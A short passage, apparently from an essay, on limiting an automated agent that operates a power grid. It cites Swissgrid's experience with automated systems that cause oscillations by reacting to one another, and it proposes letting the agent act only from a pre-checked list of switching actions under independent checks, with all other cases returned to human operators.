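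But this success doesn't transfer easily to decisions with worse consequences. Swissgrid's autopilot places orders that other reserves can correct, but a new pricing rule still threatened to make its forecasts unreliable. Automated systems can also react to one another. Swissgrid advises energy companies to adjust their output in small steps to avoid oscillations, in which the companies all correct the same imbalance and create the opposite one. Agents that each work well alone could cause these oscillations faster than an operator could understand them.

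As a reasonable middle course for the power line, the grid company could let the agent carry out switching actions from a short list that engineers have checked in advance, but only when meter readings match its forecast and an independent simulator shows no overload. The agent would return every other case to the operator, ideally with enough time left to cut the generator. The company could add to the list as the agent's record improved, though a run of quiet evenings wouldn't justify extending it to storms.
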